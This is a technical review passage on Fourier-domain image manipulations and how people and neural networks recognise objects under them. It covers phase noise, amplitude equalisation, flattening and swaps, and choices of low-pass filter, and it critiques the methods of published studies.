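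The split into signal and noise relates phase noise to another test, recognition in phase-scrambled noise, in which the object keeps its own phases and the researcher adds a fully scrambled picture on top. Showing the object at 64% of its contrast under noise at 77% closely approximates phase noise with a width of 90 degrees. Adding the noise separately gives the researcher more control. One can hold the noise constant and vary only the object's contrast, or take the noise from a different picture so that its spectrum gives no information about the class. With phase noise, the signal always weakens as the noise grows, and the noise always has the spectrum of the original picture. The drawback of adding the noise separately is that the amplitudes of the mixture vary at random, so it no longer has exactly the amplitude spectrum of the original.

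### Colour pictures

The red, green and blue channels of a colour picture should all get the same phase shifts, as in the experiment of Wichmann and colleagues. A pixel's colour depends on the balance between the channels, so if the red and green waves at the same frequency shift differently, they overlap in new places and produce colours that were not in the photograph.

The difference is clearest for a grey photograph stored in three identical channels. Applying the same phase shifts to all three channels turns it into grey clouds, whereas applying separate shifts to each channel turns it into multicoloured clouds. At full scrambling, separate shifts also reduce the contrast of the three channels' average to 58% of its original value. A drop in accuracy could then come from the strange colours or the weaker light-dark pattern as well as from the scrambled phases.

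Applying the same phase shifts to every colour channel preserves the mean colour and the correlations between channels, so a fully scrambled picture of a parrot on a branch still shows which colours go together. A test of whether the amplitude spectrum alone identifies a class should therefore use grey pictures, or at least equalise the mean colour.

### How much phase noise people tolerate

Wichmann and colleagues flashed two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds, one containing an animal and the other a landscape, plants or rocks. Both had the same amount of phase noise, and observers had to pick the one with the animal. Thirteen people saw colour pictures and thirteen saw grey ones, with 50 trials at each of eight noise widths.

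Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to 90 degrees, where noise already makes up more than half of the contrast power. It was still above 75% at 120 degrees, and just above chance (50%) at 180 degrees. Colour raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. This tolerance is surprising because, according to the paper, Burr had found that people notice a phase shift of about 30 degrees in simple gratings. Noticing that a pattern has changed is evidently a different task from recognising what it shows.

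Wichmann and colleagues conclude that phase noise makes pictures harder to judge by breaking up edges and object boundaries, in addition to weakening the original image. To test this, they had the same observers judge pictures with reduced contrast and no noise. The observers did better on these than on phase-noise pictures that should have had the same surviving contrast.

But their conversion from width to contrast needs a correction. They take the cosine of the average size of the shift, which is 45 degrees at a width of 90, and get 0.72. The correct factor is the average of the cosines, $\sin(w)/w$, which is 0.64. Under their rule, a picture at 50% contrast corresponds to a width of 120 degrees, but the correct value is about 109. For 25% contrast, the figures are 151 and 142. The correction brings the two curves about ten degrees closer together in this range. It probably does not close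 the gap, because lowering the contrast only dims the original, while phase noise dims it and adds cloud-like patterns.

Phase noise also impairs more detailed classifications. Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies*, showed people pictures for 12.5 milliseconds and asked them to tell animals from cars, birds from other animals, or ducks from pigeons. They added phase noise at four levels from 20% to 50%, mainly to keep near-perfect scores from hiding differences between conditions. As the noise grew, accuracy fell and responses slowed in all three tasks, but the pattern across frequency bands stayed the same.

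### Networks trained on ImageNet

In a 2018 phase-noise experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people were slightly more accurate than all three networks. Their advantage was much larger for blur, high-pass filtering and pixel noise. As the phase noise grew, the networks' confidence fell and their probabilities spread over more of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With pixel noise, however, their confidence rose again at the highest noise levels, even though most of their answers were wrong.

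De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) found a much wider gap in a later experiment, reported in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*. They asked 14 people and four networks whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle. They had fine-tuned the networks, already trained on ImageNet, on 3,130 undistorted pictures of animals and vehicles. The test used 576 new colour pictures.

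De Cesarei and colleagues blended the phases of each picture with random phases instead of using a noise width, and varied the weight of the random part from 0 to 100%. The ordinary average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, which is nearly opposite to both, so they used a method by Dakin and colleagues that averages directions instead of numbers. The choice of method can change a result. Wichmann and colleagues recount that an earlier imaging study of monkeys found a V-shaped relation between phase noise and activity in the visual cortex, and that Dakin's group traced this to a possible artefact in the way the noise was mixed in.

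The surviving fraction puts both scales on common ground. If the picture has phase $\varphi$, the noise has phase $\rho$ and the noise has weight $p$, the blended phase is the direction of

$$(1-p)\,e^{i\varphi} + p\,e^{i\rho}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this direction lies halfway between the two phases. The shift is then uniform between −90 and +90 degrees, so a weight of 50% is equivalent to a noise width of 90 degrees. For other weights, averaging the cosine of the shift over all values of $\rho$ gives the surviving fraction, and the equivalent noise width is the one with the same fraction. The table gives the equivalent widths for the weights at which each observer reached 80% correct.

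| | Weight of random phases at 80% correct | Surviving fraction | Equivalent noise width |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 0.38 | 124° |
| DenseNet-201 | 43% | 0.84 | 58° |
| ResNet-50 | 42% | 0.85 | 55° |
| VGG-16 | 37% | 0.91 | 43° |
| AlexNet | 34% | 0.93 | 37° |

The human threshold fits well with the 2006 experiment, in which people also scored above 75% at 120 degrees. The networks needed more than twice as much of each component to survive.

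Several differences in design could explain why this gap is much larger than the one from 2018. People saw each picture for 800 milliseconds instead of 200, and no noise mask is described. The pictures were in colour, and the task had two classes instead of 16. The networks' final layers were newly trained, using only clean pictures. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so their estimates of the human advantage under phase noise may not hold for other set-ups.

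De Cesarei and colleagues also found that people and networks gave the same answers to individual pictures more often than expected from their accuracies at two of the four noise levels that both had seen. It is unclear which two, because the paper gives the two most degraded levels in its results section but the two least degraded in its discussion. In a second experiment, the researchers flattened the spectra of all pictures before fine-tuning and testing. This hardly changed the phase-noise thresholds, except AlexNet's, which fell from 34% to 29%. Little change is expected from the split into signal and noise, because flattening amplifies both by the same factor at each frequency, so their ratio stays the same.

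### Transformers and vision-language models

The models that had overtaken people on phase noise by 2021 included several trained on far more data than the networks of 2018. Geirhos and colleagues found that the amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy across the whole benchmark. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, did better than convolutional networks even with the same 1.3 million training pictures, and better still with 14 million. SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures, brought clear gains on pixel noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, but not on phase noise.

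Geirhos and colleagues found that, on sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, the pictures that more accurate models got wrong were closer to the ones people got wrong. They found no such trend on phase noise or the other eleven datasets where models had outperformed people.

Xu and colleagues found that under phase noise, error consistency between people drops sharply once the pictures become hard, well before accuracy reaches chance. Under high-pass filtering, it declines more gradually. Different random phase shifts cannot explain the drop, because all observers saw identical pictures with identical noise. At noise widths where people fail on different pictures from one another, we can learn little about a model from its low error consistency with a person.

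Xu and colleagues also compared types of model. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, made the most consistently human-like errors across all distortions combined. The abstract ranks convolutional networks above vision transformers under mild distortion and below them under strong distortion, but the introduction reports the reverse.

Neither ranking is specific to phase noise, and nor are the benchmark's overall scores. A model could score high overall by doing very well on sketches and only passably on phase noise. Anyone making a claim about phase should therefore report the phase-noise curve, which is possible because the *modelvshuman* software can evaluate each dataset separately.

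### Accuracy at full scrambling

A classifier that still beats chance on grey pictures at a width of 180 degrees must be using the amplitude spectrum, which includes the mean brightness. On colour pictures, it may also be using the mean colour or the correlations between channels. Wichmann and colleagues suggest that their observers learned from the feedback after each trial to use the original picture's dominant orientations, which are still visible as a faint grain in the clouds.

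Above-chance accuracy on phase-scrambled images shows that these cues differ between the classes in the test set and that the classifier can use them when no others are available. It doesn't show how much the classifier uses them on ordinary photographs, because it may rely on the overall grain of a picture only when it finds no object, much as people do.

How well a classifier does on phase-scrambled images also depends on the classes. Wichmann and colleagues cite work by Torralba and Oliva, who separated natural from man-made scenes with 80% accuracy using three numbers computed from each amplitude spectrum, and with up to 94% using more elaborate methods. A classifier could score very well on such classes without any phase information, though cats and dogs are presumably harder to tell apart by their amplitude spectra.

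Chance accuracy is more ambiguous. The spectra of the classes may not differ, they may differ in a way that this classifier never learned to use, or its answers may have collapsed onto one or two labels, as those of ResNet-152 did. The simplest way to separate the first explanation from the others is to train a small classifier on the amplitude spectra themselves. If it beats chance on new pictures, the spectra differ between classes. Geirhos and colleagues showed that failure on partly scrambled pictures need not mean that the information is missing. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on phase noise, and it beat people by a large margin at an intermediate noise width.

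The full set of probabilities can help distinguish a network that has collapsed onto a few labels from one that has lost information. The raw data files in Geirhos and colleagues' repository list the probability of the correct class and its rank among the 16 classes for every picture and network. The 2018 analysis did not use these columns.

Chance accuracy at full scrambling also does not show that a classifier recognises objects by their shape, because a network that relied entirely on local texture could fall to chance too. Scrambling shifts waves that span the whole picture, so it destroys small-scale structure along with large. The short edges that make up fur or brickwork depend on phases lining up just as much as the outline of the animal or house does. Scrambling also spreads the spectrum of each patch over the entire image and mixes the object with its background.

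## Equalising, flattening and swapping the amplitude spectrum

Phase scrambling keeps an image's amplitudes and destroys its phases. To do the reverse, a researcher keeps the phases and replaces the amplitudes. If $F(u,v)$ is the transform of the image and $B(u,v)$ is the new amplitude spectrum, the transform of the altered image is

$$F'(u,v) = B(u,v)\,\frac{F(u,v)}{|F(u,v)|}$$

The fraction has magnitude 1, so it contributes only the phase. $B$ is the mean amplitude spectrum of the dataset in power equalisation, a constant in spectral flattening, and another image's amplitude spectrum in an amplitude swap.

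| Operation | Do all images get the same amplitudes? | Balance of coarse and fine patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Power equalisation | Yes | Like an average photograph |
| Spectral flattening | Yes | Shifted strongly towards fine patterns |
| Amplitude swap | No, each image gets a donor's | Like the donor photograph |

Equalising and flattening test whether a classifier can classify an image without its original amplitudes. Swapping amplitudes between images of two classes tests whether the classifier predicts the class that supplied the amplitudes or the one that supplied the phases.

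### Which mean to use, and how much noise it adds

Geirhos and colleagues averaged the amplitudes of their test images. *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*, a comparison of macaques and people, averaged the power instead. If two pictures have amplitudes of 2 and 6 at some frequency, the mean amplitude is 4, but the mean power is 20, which corresponds to an amplitude of 4.47. Both methods remove every difference between the images' amplitude spectra, but averaging the power produces slightly more contrast and gives high-contrast pictures more weight.

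The macaque study limits that influence by first giving every picture the same mean grey (128 on a scale from 0 to 255) and the same standard deviation (20.4). Without this step, the pictures with the highest contrast would have the most effect on the common spectrum, even though applying that spectrum would then equalise the contrast. The low contrast also makes clipping rare, because black and white are both more than six standard deviations from the mean.

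Equalisation disturbs every picture, even one from a class whose mean spectrum matches the overall average. The spectrum of a single photograph is jagged, with large differences between neighbouring components, while the mean over many photographs is smooth. Replacing the photograph's spectrum with the mean strengthens some components and weakens others. Components that cancelled out in a patch of plain sky no longer do, so faint, cloudy noise appears in the picture.

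An identity that Yıldırım derives for swaps inside networks also applies to pictures. Leaving out the zero-frequency term, the correlation between the original and the altered picture is

$$r = \frac{\sum |F(u,v)|\,B(u,v)}{\sqrt{\sum |F(u,v)|^2\;\sum B(u,v)^2}}$$

The phases drop out because both pictures share them. The value of $r$ then depends on how widely single spectra scatter around the mean. If they scatter as much as the spectra of random noise do, $r$ is $\sqrt{\pi}/2$, or about 0.89, after power equalisation. After a swap between two pictures with the same average spectrum, it falls to $\pi/4$, or about 0.79, because both spectra scatter around that average. Phase noise leaves the same fractions of the original at widths of about 48 and 67 degrees. Real photographs will not fit this model exactly, but it gives a rough size for the disturbance.

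A drop in accuracy after power equalisation may therefore come from the added noise rather than the missing amplitude cue. One way to separate the two is to add a second version in which each picture gets the mean spectrum of its own class. Both versions contain about the same amount of noise, but only the second preserves the amplitude differences between classes. If a classifier does equally well on both, its accuracy did not depend on those differences. The same comparison works for swaps, using donors from the same class in one condition and from different classes in the other.

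### Flattening as a high-pass filter

In a picture with a $1/f$ spectrum, the component at frequency $f$ has amplitude $a/f$ for some constant $a$. To give every component the amplitude $c$, flattening has to multiply it by

$$\frac{c}{a/f} = \frac{c}{a}\,f$$

Flattening multiplies each amplitude by a factor proportional to its frequency, so it raises the amplitude at 64 cycles per image 64-fold relative to 1 cycle, and the power 4,096-fold. In a 224-pixel picture, the share of contrast power at 8 cycles or below falls from a little under half to about 0.4%, and the share above 56 cycles rises from about 15% to 80%. Differentiating an image also multiplies amplitudes by frequency, which is why Oppenheim and Lim's phase-only pictures looked like noisy high-pass filtered ones.

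Some of that noise was already in the photograph. When a picture is out of focus, its highest frequencies may contain little except sensor noise and compression errors, and flattening gives these frequencies the same amplitude as all the others.

By Parseval's theorem, a flattened picture of $N$ by $N$ pixels keeps the original's standard deviation $\sigma$ if the constant $c$ is about $N\sigma$, or 45 for a 224-pixel picture with a standard deviation of 0.2. Setting the amplitudes to 1 without rescaling gives a standard deviation of about 0.0045, roughly one grey level out of 256, so the picture looks uniform. The zero-frequency term must keep its original value, as in phase scrambling.

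Flattened and power-equalised versions of a picture contain the same information, because anyone who knows the mean spectrum can turn one into the other. Both discard the picture's own amplitudes, so if a network scores much lower on the flattened version, the cause must be the unfamiliar balance of frequencies or clipping. Power equalisation is therefore the better test for an amplitude cue in a network trained on ordinary photographs. Adding a flattened condition shows how sensitive the network is to the balance of frequencies.

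### Do people detect animals from the power spectrum?

People can tell whether a photograph contains an animal after seeing it for a small fraction of a second. Power equalisation became important in vision science because researchers suspected that people might do this using a simple statistic of the power spectrum, without finding the animal. Torralba and Oliva, who had found that scene categories differ in their average power spectra, suggested in 2003 that such a statistic could also predict whether a scene contains an object such as an animal.

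The amplitude spectrum provides a weak cue to whether a scene contains an animal. In *Classification of natural scenes using global image statistics*, a classifier that used only the Fourier spectrum detected animals with 70% accuracy. Accuracy was 67% with the high frequencies alone and 50% with the low frequencies alone. It was also 67% with just two numbers, the power in the vertical and horizontal orientations at the highest frequencies. People detect animals far more accurately than the classifier did in any of these conditions.

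Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner (2005) tested the suspicion in *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes*. They showed people original pictures and versions whose amplitude spectrum had been replaced with the mean spectrum of 1,476 images. Each picture appeared for 13 to 167 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. People reached 75% correct at 20 to 30 milliseconds with both kinds of picture.

In *Classification of Natural Scenes*, Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2006) compared people with a linear classifier that worked on the amplitude spectra of 11,000 images. They then gave 400 of the images the same amplitude spectrum. The classifier necessarily fell to chance, while people became only slightly less accurate. People still found the same images easy and still classified them faster than the others, so equalisation had not removed whatever made those images easy.

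The full study, *Animal detection in natural scenes* (Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues, 2010), reports three experiments. In the first two, performance was essentially independent of the power spectrum, yet the spectral cue correlated with how easy an image was to classify. Wichmann and colleagues suggest that this is because photographers who sell to commercial picture libraries usually separate the animal from its background, for instance by keeping it sharp against a blur. This changes the spectrum and also makes the animal easier to see, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. The third experiment was consistent with this explanation.

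About half of the pictures in the macaque study came from one of these libraries, the Corel database, and the rest came from internet searches. Many of the pictures without animals contained other conspicuous objects, and many of the animals were hard to separate from the background. Macaques and people performed similarly on the equalised versions.

These experiments concern only whether a picture contains an animal, and the results may differ for other tasks. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, noted that the evidence on scenes was mixed. They proposed that the amplitude spectrum does not help to tell a highway from a street but may help to tell natural scenes from man-made ones.

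The 2010 analysis gives reason to be cautious about correlational evidence from classifiers. If a network does better on pictures whose spectra are typical of their class, that could be because it uses the spectrum, or because photographers who compose a picture clearly also produce a typical spectrum. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the spectrum.

### Networks on power-equalised pictures

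In the 2018 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, people were slightly more accurate than all three networks on power-equalised pictures, but the networks had not been trained on such pictures. The same study trained networks on several other distortions, and they then beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but it did not train any on power equalisation. The networks' small deficit could therefore reflect noise, unfamiliarity or some use of the missing amplitudes. By 2021, the best models had overtaken people on this test.

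The experiment shows that these networks do not need the amplitude spectrum of the whole picture to recognise most objects, but it does not show whether they use texture. Equalising fixes only the spectrum of the full image. A patch of fur and a patch of grass within it can still have different spectra, because the phases of the full image determine where each pattern is strong. The early layers of a convolutional network respond to such patches. A classifier that used only local texture might do quite well on power-equalised pictures.

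### The cotton and lace experiment

Amplitudes also affect how quickly a network learns. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained networks with a single hidden layer of 30 units to tell cotton from lace in greyscale patches of 8, 16 or 32 pixels on each side. The networks learned to output 1 for cotton and −1 for lace. Ricci and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for testing and averaged the results over eight runs with different random starting weights.

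They first trained networks on ordinary patches and tested them throughout training on both ordinary patches and hybrids. Each hybrid had the amplitudes of one texture and the phases of another, and counted as a member of the class that supplied its amplitudes. When the networks began to improve, they did about equally well on both, so they must have been using amplitudes alone. As training went on, the networks did worse on the hybrids than on the ordinary patches, because they had begun to use phases as well.

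Next, Ricci and colleagues trained new networks on altered patches. In one version they flattened every amplitude spectrum, and in another they gave each lace patch the amplitudes of a cotton patch. This swap works like power equalisation at the level of the two classes. Individual patches still have different spectra, but the differences don't indicate the class. In both versions, only the phases can distinguish cotton from lace.

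Networks started to learn much later on the flattened patches than on the originals. They started considerably earlier on patches with matched amplitudes than on flattened ones, although the amplitudes did not help distinguish the classes. Ricci and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on a ten-class version of ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They kept the overall strength of the pictures the same in all versions, so a difference in contrast does not explain the delay.

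The theory of Ricci and colleagues explains why a $1/f$ spectrum might help. They consider a single artificial neuron that has to tell two classes of input apart, one of which is noise. Each input has $N$ values, and the classes differ only in their phases at one frequency. The neuron's random starting weights overlap with any given direction by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With a flat spectrum, the phase signal first enters the training loss through the fourth power of this overlap, or about $1/N^2$, so the loss has almost no slope at the start. They prove that learning from one example at a time fails if the number of examples is far below $N^3$, and succeeds if it is sufficiently far above $N^3\log^2 N$. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, $N^3$ is about 17 million, and for 32 by 32 pixels it is about a billion.

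A spectrum that is not flat multiplies the signal by $\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the input variance at the frequency that carries the signal. When $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt{N}$, the signal rises from $1/N^2$ to $1/N$. Ricci and colleagues conjecture, without a full proof, that the number of examples needed then grows only slightly faster than $N$.

A classifier trained on flattened images that scores poorly after a fixed number of steps may therefore simply have started learning late, which the full learning curve would show. The experiment is weaker evidence about finished classifiers, because the cotton and lace networks relied on amplitudes early in training but on both amplitudes and phases by the end, and because a pattern's position in the patch hardly matters for textures, unlike for objects.

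### Which donor does a network follow?

When a hybrid image combines the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another, people recognise the photograph that supplied the phases, as Oppenheim and Lim showed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* that convolutional networks tend to classify the hybrid by the image that supplied the amplitudes. In their main example, which combines the phases of a revolver with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle, people see a revolver but the network predicts "jigsaw puzzle". They also show four pairs of small pictures, two from CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and two from SVHN, a set of house numbers that the network had not learned to classify. In each pair, swapping the amplitudes also swaps the network's predictions.

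These examples show that a network can assign a hybrid to the class of its amplitude donor. But Chen and colleagues selected them, and do not count how often this happens. The hybrid also takes on the donor's overall colour unless the researcher leaves the zero-frequency terms unswapped. In small photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, that colour might be enough to change the predicted class.

For quantitative evidence, Chen and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from various combinations of amplitudes and phases, each either complete or limited to low, middle or high frequencies, and trained a ResNet-18 on each combination. Accuracy varied more when amplitudes were missing than when phases were missing. They conclude that training relies more on the amplitude spectrum and neglects the phase spectrum.

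The way they filled the gaps weakens this conclusion. They replaced every missing amplitude and phase with the number 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 32-pixel photograph with typical contrast has amplitudes of around 50 at 1 cycle per image and 3 or 4 at 16 cycles. An amplitude of 1 therefore makes most components very weak, and if pixel values run from 0 to 255, it practically deletes them. Components this weak contribute almost no phase information, so removing amplitudes also removes most of the phase information at the same frequencies, while removing phases leaves much of the amplitude in place. Even a network that used only phases would be expected to perform worse with missing amplitudes than with missing phases.

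Yıldırım tested hybrids on a larger scale, making two from each of 2,488 pairs of pictures from different classes of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When Yıldırım swapped the spectra of the pictures themselves, the two networks with reported results each identified the phase donor's class only about 14% of the time, compared with about 78% accuracy on intact pictures.

That figure fits Chen and colleagues' claim, but a simpler explanation is that swapping amplitudes adds noise. The other 86% of answers could name the amplitude donor or any of the 98 remaining classes, and Yıldırım does not give the breakdown in the text. By the estimate above, a hybrid keeps about 0.79 of its phase donor. Under phase noise, the networks that De Cesarei and colleagues tested needed at least 0.84 to reach 80% accuracy, while people needed only 0.38. The noise from a swap could therefore be enough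 to make a network fail while leaving a person almost unaffected.

Settling the question would require counting how often the network assigns hybrids to the phase donor's class, the amplitude donor's class or neither, over many random pairs, and repeating the test with donors from the same class. If accuracy falls just as far with same-class donors, noise is the main problem. If the network assigns hybrids to the amplitude donor's class far more often than chance, it does use amplitudes when they conflict with phases.

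### Amplitude swaps as training data

Chen and colleagues also use swaps to train networks. In the first version of their method, a training picture keeps its own phase and label but takes the amplitudes of another picture. In the second version, the phase and amplitudes come from two randomly altered copies of the same picture, for example rotated by different amounts. The table gives average results (lower is better) on standard test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. The ImageNet-C column gives error relative to that of AlexNet, an older network.

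| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error | ImageNet-C relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 55.6% | 80.6% |
| Swaps between pictures | 19.7% | 46.6% | 69.3% |
| Swaps between copies of one picture | 12.2% | 36.8% | 70.5% |
| Both kinds of swap | 10.0% | 33.9% | 65.0% |
| AugMix (no swaps) | 12.5% | 38.3% | 68.4% |

AugMix blends several random alterations of a picture without directly changing its spectrum. The single-picture swaps use the same kinds of alteration and do only slightly better than AugMix on the small pictures and slightly worse on ImageNet-C, so the alterations probably account for much of the swaps' benefit. Swaps between pictures show the effect of exchanging amplitudes more clearly, because they add only that exchange to the usual random flips and crops. They cut the error on CIFAR-10-C by about a third and raised the error on undistorted ImageNet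 pictures only from 23.9% to 24.4%.

Swapping amplitude spectra between pictures also made networks better at detecting unfamiliar ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a network trained on CIFAR-10 was more confident about a CIFAR-10 picture than about one from another dataset 88.1% of the time without the swaps and 93.1% with them. They also trained a ResNet-18 to classify both the picture that supplied a hybrid's phase and the one that supplied its amplitude, varying the weight given to each task. The network did better on corrupted and unfamiliar pictures as the weight on the phase task increased.

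Training with unreliable amplitudes makes networks more robust, but this does not show that ordinary networks fail because they depend on amplitudes. Hybrids are noisy images with correct labels, and training on noisy images may help with other kinds of corruption regardless of what the network relied on before.

### Swapping phases inside a network

Yıldırım's main experiment moves the swap from the picture to the network's hidden layers. A hidden layer turns each picture into a large array of numbers, called activations. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations for pictures A and B. The hybrid is

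$$\tilde h = |h_A|\,\phi(h_B)$$

where $|h_A|$ is the size of each activation for A and $\phi(h_B)$ is the phase of the corresponding activation for B. Yıldırım puts $\tilde h$ back into the layer, lets the network finish, and records whether it names A, B or something else.

The definition of phase depends on the network. In PRISM2D, which Yıldırım designed, activations are complex and their phase is their angle, while in networks with real activations, phase is the sign. Yıldırım also takes the Fourier transform of whole feature maps (the grids of activations that a layer produces) and swaps the phases of the transforms. The test also included the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the convolutional network ResNet-50, and GFNet, which filters its activations in the Fourier domain.

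| Network | Answers that name the phase or sign donor, by the last block |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91% |
| ResNet-50 (sign, before rectification) | 88% |
| PRISM2D | 76% |
| GFNet | 75% |

Chance is 1%. The transformer follows the sign donor from its first block, while ResNet-50 hardly does so until its last few.

These high rates would be weak evidence if the sizes of the activations no longer depended on the picture, because the hybrid would then be nearly identical to B's activations. Yıldırım tested for this and found that the sizes for different pictures correlate at only about 0.6 in the deeper layers. When a third picture, C, replaced B as the phase donor in PRISM2D's layer 9, 84.3% of answers matched C and only 2.7% still matched B. In GFNet's layer 11, 74.5% matched C, but 12.0% still matched B, so the control is less conclusive there.

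Yıldırım also applied the equivalent of power equalisation inside the networks, replacing the size of each activation with its average over a batch of pictures. PRISM2D and GFNet stayed close to their normal 78% accuracy, and the transformer stayed above 90%. Randomising the phases reduced accuracy to about 2%. According to the paper's introduction, setting all sizes to 1, the internal equivalent of flattening, also reduced accuracy to chance. Flattening preserves every phase, so these networks need a normal range of activation sizes as well as the phases, even if those sizes are averages.

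In ResNet-50, by contrast, swapping signs after a block had no effect, and averaging the sizes reduced accuracy almost to chance. Each block ends with a rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative activations to zero and so leaves no negative signs to swap. Yıldırım got the 88% by swapping signs just before the rectifier. Suppose three activations there are (3, −2, 1) for A and (−1, 4, 2) for B. The hybrid, with A's sizes and B's signs, is (−3, 2, 1), which becomes (0, 2, 1) after rectification. The same two units are active as for B, whose activations become (0, 4, 2), while A's become (3, 0, 1). Swapping signs before rectification therefore changes which units are active. After rectification, that pattern is part of the sizes, which explains why averaging them does so much harm.

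The Fourier phases of ResNet-50's feature maps matter mainly in its early layers. When phases were swapped near the second block, the network predicted the class of the image that supplied the phases about 70% of the time, and the effect declined in later blocks. Just before the output, the network averages each feature map over all positions, which leaves only the zero-frequency term. Swapping only that term there transferred the class in 93% of cases. By then, the strength of each feature identifies the class, regardless of where the feature was in the picture.

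The internal swaps do not refute Chen and colleagues, because the sign of an activation differs from the phase of a wave in the picture. A unit might measure a picture's high-frequency power and subtract a threshold. Its sign could then separate lace from cotton, and swapping the sign would swap the answer, even though the unit had used only the picture's amplitudes. Yıldırım acknowledges that the experiments cover a family of related codes instead of a single kind of phase, and calls the link between signs and shape only a loose analogy. The experiments establish how the later layers of these networks use the output of the earlier ones, but learning which part of a picture's spectrum the network uses still requires changing the picture.

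## Low-pass filtering

A low-pass filter leaves every phase unchanged and multiplies the amplitudes by a factor that falls as frequency rises. The factor can fall gradually or all at once, so two filters described as removing "everything above 14 cycles per image" can produce quite different pictures.

### Gaussian blur and the sharp cutoff

A sharp circular cutoff keeps every component inside a circle around zero frequency and removes the rest. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using weights that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels. This is equivalent to multiplying the image's Fourier transform by the transform of the weights. That transform is also a bell curve, so the blur scales each component's amplitude by a factor that falls smoothly as frequency rises.

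A sharp cutoff separates frequencies cleanly but distorts edges. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a sharp cutoff at 14 cycles per picture width turns a jump from dark to light into a ramp with ripples on both sides, an effect called ringing. The ripples are 16 pixels from crest to crest. On the light side, the first crest overshoots by about 9% of the jump, the trough after it falls 5% short, and the next crest overshoots by 3%. The ripples come from components that were already in the picture but were cancelled out by the higher frequencies that the filter removed. A classifier may respond to the ripples as it would to real stripes, so a drop in accuracy after a sharp cutoff can come from the ripples as well as from the loss of high frequencies.

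A Gaussian blur cannot cause ringing, because its weights are all positive and each new pixel therefore lies between the darkest and lightest of the old ones. This also keeps every pixel within the displayable range. A filter that does ring can overshoot that range next to a white area, and clipping the overshoot adds back some high frequencies.

The Butterworth filter is a compromise. It multiplies the amplitude at frequency $f$ by

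$$H(f) = \frac{1}{1+(f/f_c)^{2n}}$$

where $f_c$ is the frequency at which the amplitude halves, and the order $n$ sets the steepness. (Electrical engineers usually take the square root of this expression, which leaves 71% of the amplitude at $f_c$, so it is worth reporting the formula.) *Saccade-Contingent Rendering* (2024), a study of whether people notice reduced resolution after an eye movement, used a Butterworth filter specifically to avoid ringing.

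| Amplitude left at | half the cutoff | the cutoff | 1.5 times the cutoff | twice the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cutoff | 100% | drops to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Butterworth, order 6 | 100% | 50% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Butterworth, order 2 | 94% | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| Gaussian | 84% | 50% | 21% | 6% |

The choice of filter can reverse a result. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, asked students to sort briefly flashed scenes into six categories, such as beach or office. Each scene kept only its low frequencies (below 1 cycle per degree) or only its high ones (above 6), and all versions had the same contrast. With a sharp cutoff, the 18 students in the analysis did better on the low-pass scenes. With a Gaussian filter they did much better on the high-pass scenes, and with either of two Butterworth filters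 there was no clear difference. Perfetto and colleagues think the Gaussian filter let low frequencies leak into the high-pass scenes, and they recommend the second-order Butterworth filter.

### From blur width to frequency

Papers usually give the strength of a blur in pixels, which means little until one converts it to a frequency. With $f$ in cycles per pixel, a Gaussian blur multiplies each amplitude by

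$$H(f) = e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2}$$

Setting this to one half and solving for $f$ gives

$$f_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi s}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}} \approx \frac{0.187}{s}$$

Multiplying the result by the picture's width in pixels converts it to cycles per image, giving about $42/s$ for a width of 224 pixels. The power halves at a lower frequency, about $30/s$. The table also gives estimates of how much contrast power remains in a picture with a $1/f$ amplitude spectrum.

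| Blur $s$ (pixels) | Amplitude halves at (cycles per image) | Contrast power left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 71% |
| 2.5 | 17 | 53% |
| 3 | 14 | 50% |
| 7 | 6 | 34% |
| 10 | 4 | 27% |
| 15 | 3 | 19% |
| 40 | 1 | 4% |

Even a blur of 10 pixels, which leaves little more than the layout of the scene, keeps over a quarter of the power. A blur of a given width in pixels has a weaker effect on a larger image. In an image 512 pixels across, a blur of 2.5 pixels halves the amplitude at 38 cycles per image, compared with 17 in the smaller image.

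Blurring a picture with width $s_1$ and then $s_2$ is equivalent to a single blur of width $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, so adding a 2.5-pixel blur to a 10-pixel blur increases the total width to only 10.3 pixels.

### Borders and kernel size

Pixels near the border lack some neighbours, so the software has to supply the missing values. A filter that works on the Fourier transform treats the picture as a tile that repeats in all directions, so sky at the top mixes with ground at the bottom. A sharp cutoff also produces ringing at the seams between tiles. Padding the picture first, or mirroring it at the edges, reduces these artefacts. Perfetto and colleagues mention both remedies but used neither.

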